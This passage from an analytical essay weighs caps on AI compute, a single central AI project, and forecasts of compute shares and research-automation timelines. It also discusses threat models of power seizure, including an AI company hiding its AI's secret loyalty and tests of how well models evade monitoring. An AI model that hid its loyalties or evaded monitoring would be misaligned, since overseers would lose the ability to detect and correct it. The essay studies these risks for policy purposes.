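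OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on "pretraining loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Better algorithms would let a developer reach such a limit with less compute, so the limit would not loosen as algorithms improved. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher, at 149 compared with 137.

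Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would instead test what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies. These measures track the danger more directly, but outsiders would find them much harder to check than a count of chips.

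The Diffusion Framework exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so its threshold would rise automatically as open models improved. That makes sense for export controls, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download an equivalent. It would be a mistake in a cap meant to prevent dangerous systems, because one reckless release of an open model would raise the limit for everyone.

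### One central project

Some people want one government, or several together, to run a single project to build the most advanced AI. The project would probably be the only one with automated AI research, have a long lead, and put a few people in charge of the best models. If it took over the leading developers' chips, it might also hold most frontier compute. A share cap would forbid the project unless the law exempted it, and an absolute cap on everyone else would guarantee its lead.

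The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues could end in such a project, since they list a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions. Until then, they oppose a joint project because nobody, including an international body, knows how to give advanced AI human values. Their objection is about safety, so it would no longer apply if researchers solved that problem, but the danger of concentration would remain.

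The main argument for a central project is that it could avoid a race and so have time for safety tests. It would also have only one set of model weights to protect from theft. Defenders can add that power would be uneven without a central project too, since a few companies already control the best models and most voters have no say in who runs them. A public project could answer to legislatures and courts, and an international one could give several governments a veto.

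This reply depends on the project still obeying those institutions once it had the best AI. A formal veto would do little if the staff who would have to respect it no longer matter, or if the governments holding it rely on the project's AI for advice. Members would have more leverage if they could take away something the project needs, such as compute. Suppose a project held 60% of the world's compute, split equally among four countries. If two governments seized the data centres on their soil, the project would be left with 30%. A limit on how much of its compute could sit in one country, like the 7% limit in the Diffusion Framework, would therefore restrain such a project more than it would have restrained a private company. Each government would also need its own copy of the models and staff able to run them, or the seized data centres would be of little use.

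## Forecasts of a single actor crossing a threshold by the early 2030s

The best-known AI forecasts usually predict that two companies together will hold most of the compute, or that some developer will automate AI research, without giving a probability that one actor will do either alone. Using them to estimate whether a single actor will cross a danger threshold requires extra assumptions, which often affect the estimate more than the forecasts do.

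### Two companies with most of the compute

In a May 2026 illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share passes half in the summer of 2029 and reaches 84% after five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, not a prediction.

The calculation implicitly makes the strong assumption that growth in the rest of the world's compute will slow sharply. That compute grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only 28% in the fifth, because the two companies take 95% of the compute added that year. If everyone else's compute tripled every year instead, the two companies would not pass half of the world's total until early 2031.

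Neither version makes one company dominant. If OpenAI and Anthropic had equal amounts of compute, neither could have more than half of the world's total. OpenAI had about 59% of the pair's compute at the end of 2025. If it kept that share, it alone would have about half of the world's compute after five years in the faster version. But Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably growing faster than OpenAI, which would bring the two closer to an even split. A majority for one actor by 2031 would therefore probably require a merger, a government that could command both companies, or the collapse of one of them.

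The joint share will probably keep rising for a while. OpenAI forecasts internally that its capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which gives it the means to outbid other chip users.

Epoch AI also explains why the growth may stop. Cloud customers have committed to much of the existing capacity under long contracts. Once the leading developers have bought what is available, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. To keep the leaders' compute growing fourfold a year, that spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI started to speed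 up economic growth dramatically. The leaders may therefore come to dominate the industry just as their growth slows.

Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, gives a faster forecast. He estimates that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for the two companies, a share that would have to rise for them to reach a majority. If they began 2026 with 20% of the world's compute and the total tripled each year, they would end 2026 with 29%. They would then need about 53% of the compute added in 2027 and 2028 to hold half of the total by the end of 2028. If "by 2028" means the start of that year, they would need 61% of what is added in 2027.

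Other figures suggest a slower rise. Epoch AI cites third-party forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If world capacity grows 2.2-fold from 30 gigawatts, roughly as Europe 2031 assumes, the two companies would together have 15% to 18% of it, and would have taken about a fifth of the new capacity. Power isn't the same as computing performance, so the forecasts may differ less than they seem. Checking whether Patel was right would first require deciding whether to count gigawatts or operations.

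### Shares by country in 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts shares of the world's AI compute by region. It expects the United States to have slightly less than 70% in 2031, China about 15%, the rest of the world outside Europe about 11%, and Europe a little over 5%, after a brief peak of 8% in 2028.

The American figure is what remains after subtracting the others, so an error in any of them changes it. Europe's figure comes from a count of existing and announced data centres, and China's from work by the AI Futures Project. The European count might be too high, because companies abandon some announced projects, or too low, because it misses projects that were never made public.

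An earlier draft of Europe 2031 reports that the AI Futures Project assumed a much larger American share, 84% at the end of the decade, with 16% for China and almost nothing for anyone else. Europe 2031 rejected this because it expects substantial building in Europe, the Gulf and India. In its most ambitious scenario for Europe, Europe's share rises to 15% and the American share falls by about nine percentage points, to around 60%.

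The United States already has more than half, and it keeps a majority in all these versions. They differ in the size of that majority, and they don't cover whether any one person or institution could use it.

The forecast shares also depend on the unit, because Europe 2031 measures capacity in gigawatts and Chinese chips deliver less computing performance per watt. China's current share is about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. If the difference in efficiency stayed the same, China's forecast 15% would be about 7% of computing performance, and the American share would be about 76%. Data Centre Review's *Europe’s share of global data centre capacity set to fall by 2030* reports a forecast by the consultancy Roland Berger that Europe will have about 10% of all data centre capacity in 2030, twice the share of AI compute that Europe 2031 forecasts for a year later.

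### When AI might take over AI research

The most detailed forecasts of automated research come from the AI Futures Project. Its model begins with a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to estimate when that will happen. Let *u* be the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. If *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the time until *u* reaches a target *U* is

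*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the current speedup at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. Reaching the target would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table changes one number at a time, using other values that the project mentions, and counts from August 2026.

| What changes | Months to go | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | May 2028 |
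| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |
| Current speedup of 1.2, the top of a range METR measured | 33 | May 2029 |

METR thought its measurement of how much AI helps developers was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might not let them use it. Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. The forecast date differs by a year and a half depending on which source is used, even with the same assumptions about future AI.

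The project's full model combines this method with two others, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three gave similar dates, which reassured the forecasters somewhat. But the third method depends heavily on one setting, which controls whether task length grows faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this setting could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and in February it predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

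The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029.

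Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR attributed perhaps 80% of the company's twofold acceleration to AI. From this they inferred that AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which is 2 raised to the power 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the two ends of METR's range for the overall acceleration. The new forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. They published it quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

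Three days later, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He had recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main evidence is mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields, and replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities. Patel argues that AI research needs them even less, because mathematicians want theories that help people understand, whereas a developer only needs a training recipe that works, and a system can find one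 by trying thousands of combinations of known ideas. The argument is good for well-defined experiments, but weaker for deciding which experiments should get scarce chips, where METR's tests have found the models' judgement lacking.

Forecasters who follow the same evidence disagree about timing. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

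The dispute is about whether better software alone can keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil accepts that it might but thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. Erdil still expects AI to keep improving, and predicts that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

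| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | METR | 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 10, 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |
| November 13, 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers within a couple of years |
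| November 27, 2026 | Erdil | About 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |

Forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, have been more cautious. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Metaculus's median date for artificial general intelligence was February 2033 as of September 4, before METR's assessment came out.

### From a date to sole possession

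A forecast that the leading company will automate its research in 2027 would be equally correct whether its nearest rival followed a week or five years later, so none of these dates gives the probability that only one actor will have automated research.

The table shows the probability that the first developer to automate its research remains the only one to have done so, if each rival has a constant chance per month of automating its own, independently of the others.

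| Rivals and their average delay | Alone for at least one month | Alone for at least three months |
|---|---|---|
| One rival, six months | 85% | 61% |
| Four rivals, six months each | 51% | 14% |
| One rival, three months | 72% | 37% |
| Four rivals, three months each | 26% | 2% |

Two people could both be certain of automation in 2027 and still disagree about the chance that one developer will have it alone for three months, with one giving 61% and the other 2%. The assumption that developers' dates are independent is also doubtful. Developers hire each other's staff, buy similar chips and study each other's products, so their dates probably fall closer together than the table implies, although secrecy would spread them out again.

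The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional. They describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as its members have stated explicitly since August. Someone who gives automation by 2030 a 70% chance on that condition, but sees a 40% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2030, should give it only a 42% chance overall. A slowdown could also change the number of actors, because governments that ordered one might put all the developers under common control.

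The date is more directly relevant to exclusive access. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the work that now spreads access among people inside a developer could disappear in 2027, whether or not the developer's rivals have caught up.

### Decisive leads and world output

A forecast that one actor will gain a decisive lead depends on both the length of the lead and the speed of progress. Erdil's example of an intelligence explosion is ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the ordinary pace. At that speed, a three-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead equals about 12. A leader would need to be 18 months ahead to meet Kokotajlo's old standard of 30 years. So someone who assigns a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion should assign a lower chance to one actor gaining a decisive advantage, unless some ability such as hacking becomes decisive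 much sooner than a general lead would.

A single actor producing most of the world's output by the early 2030s looks far less likely than any of the outcomes above. Official projections show the American share still at about a quarter in 2030. To reach half by the end of 2032, the American economy would have to grow by about 23% every year from 2026 while the rest of the world grew by 3%. If the faster growth began only in 2030, it would have to be nearly 50% a year for three years. Such growth is conceivable if forecasts of superintelligence by 2030 are right, but the superintelligence would also have to build factories and power stations extremely quickly, almost entirely in one country.

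No company comes close even in very bullish forecasts. Dylan Patel describes AI developers that expect to spend trillions of dollars a year towards the end of the decade. Annual revenue of $3 trillion would be about 2% of world output in 2030, which is expected to be $150 trillion.

### Who might seize power

Forecasts about seizures of power must account for politics as well as technology. In the August 2025 AXRP interview, Davidson says that mature democracies have been very resistant to military coups but less so to slow coups by a head of state, as in Venezuela. Davidson considers AI-enabled slow coups worryingly likely, in the long run, in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders have completed the first half of the process.

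Davidson compares a coup by the US head of state with one by an AI company. A president can act openly, claiming a legitimate reason for each step. A company would have to keep its AI's loyalty secret for years, because a better test invented five years later and run on stored copies of the model would expose the plot. The company would also need control of hundreds of specialised military systems that other contractors build and inspect. These obstacles make a company coup harder in the next few years, although much more capable AI might help a company overcome them.

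Davidson also thinks that the United States probably won't dominate the rest of the world unless someone first seizes power inside the country. Many American groups favour trade and democracy and would object to subduing countries such as Britain. American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which lowers its price and gives foreigners some of the benefit. A dictator could end that competition by restricting what the companies sell.

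If this is right, forecasters shouldn't treat the thresholds as independent events. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a coup in a leading country is 5%, and the chance of world domination is 40% after a coup and 2% without one. The overall chance of world domination is then 3.9%, and about half of that comes from cases with a coup. A forecast based only on chips or months of lead could therefore miss the most important step, the coup.

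### Shared sources and a short record

The forecasts are not fully independent. Lifland and colleagues and Dwarkesh Patel both rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, helped Dwarkesh Patel research and write his essay. Europe 2031 takes its Chinese share from the AI Futures Project and its count of lithography machines from Dylan Patel. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the forecasts will be wrong.

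These forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 during that quarter. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. By November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland had also come to distrust the group's earlier model, and in August he still thought his own date of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the model's date of December 2028.

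*AI 2027* allows a small test of forecasts about concentration rather than speed. In its compute forecast from April 2025, the largest two or three AI companies reach a 15% to 20% share of world compute by the end of 2027. That share must be for each company to fit the accompanying numbers, in which the leader grows 40-fold, from about 500,000 H100-equivalents to 20 million. At a steady growth rate, the leader would have had about 1.4 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 1.7 million, so the leader was somewhat ahead of the forecast if the two groups count chips in the same way.

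The scenario also put Chinese developers about six months behind in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project later found a gap of about seven months. Its estimate that China would have 12% of world compute still looked reasonable. Its clear miss was predicting that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the forecasters concluded in August had probably not happened. A danger threshold depends most on this kind of prediction, about whether several organisations will become one actor.

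Three successes and a failure are too few to establish anyone's accuracy. Narrower questions would produce a better record, such as whether any single developer will use more than 30% of the world's running compute at the end of 2028, by Epoch AI's estimate. That question specifies the quantity, the actor, the level and who decides the answer. But Epoch AI took almost five months to publish its first estimates for the end of 2025. With the same delay, forecasters would learn the answer in May 2029, shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic pass half of the world's compute in Epoch AI's illustration.
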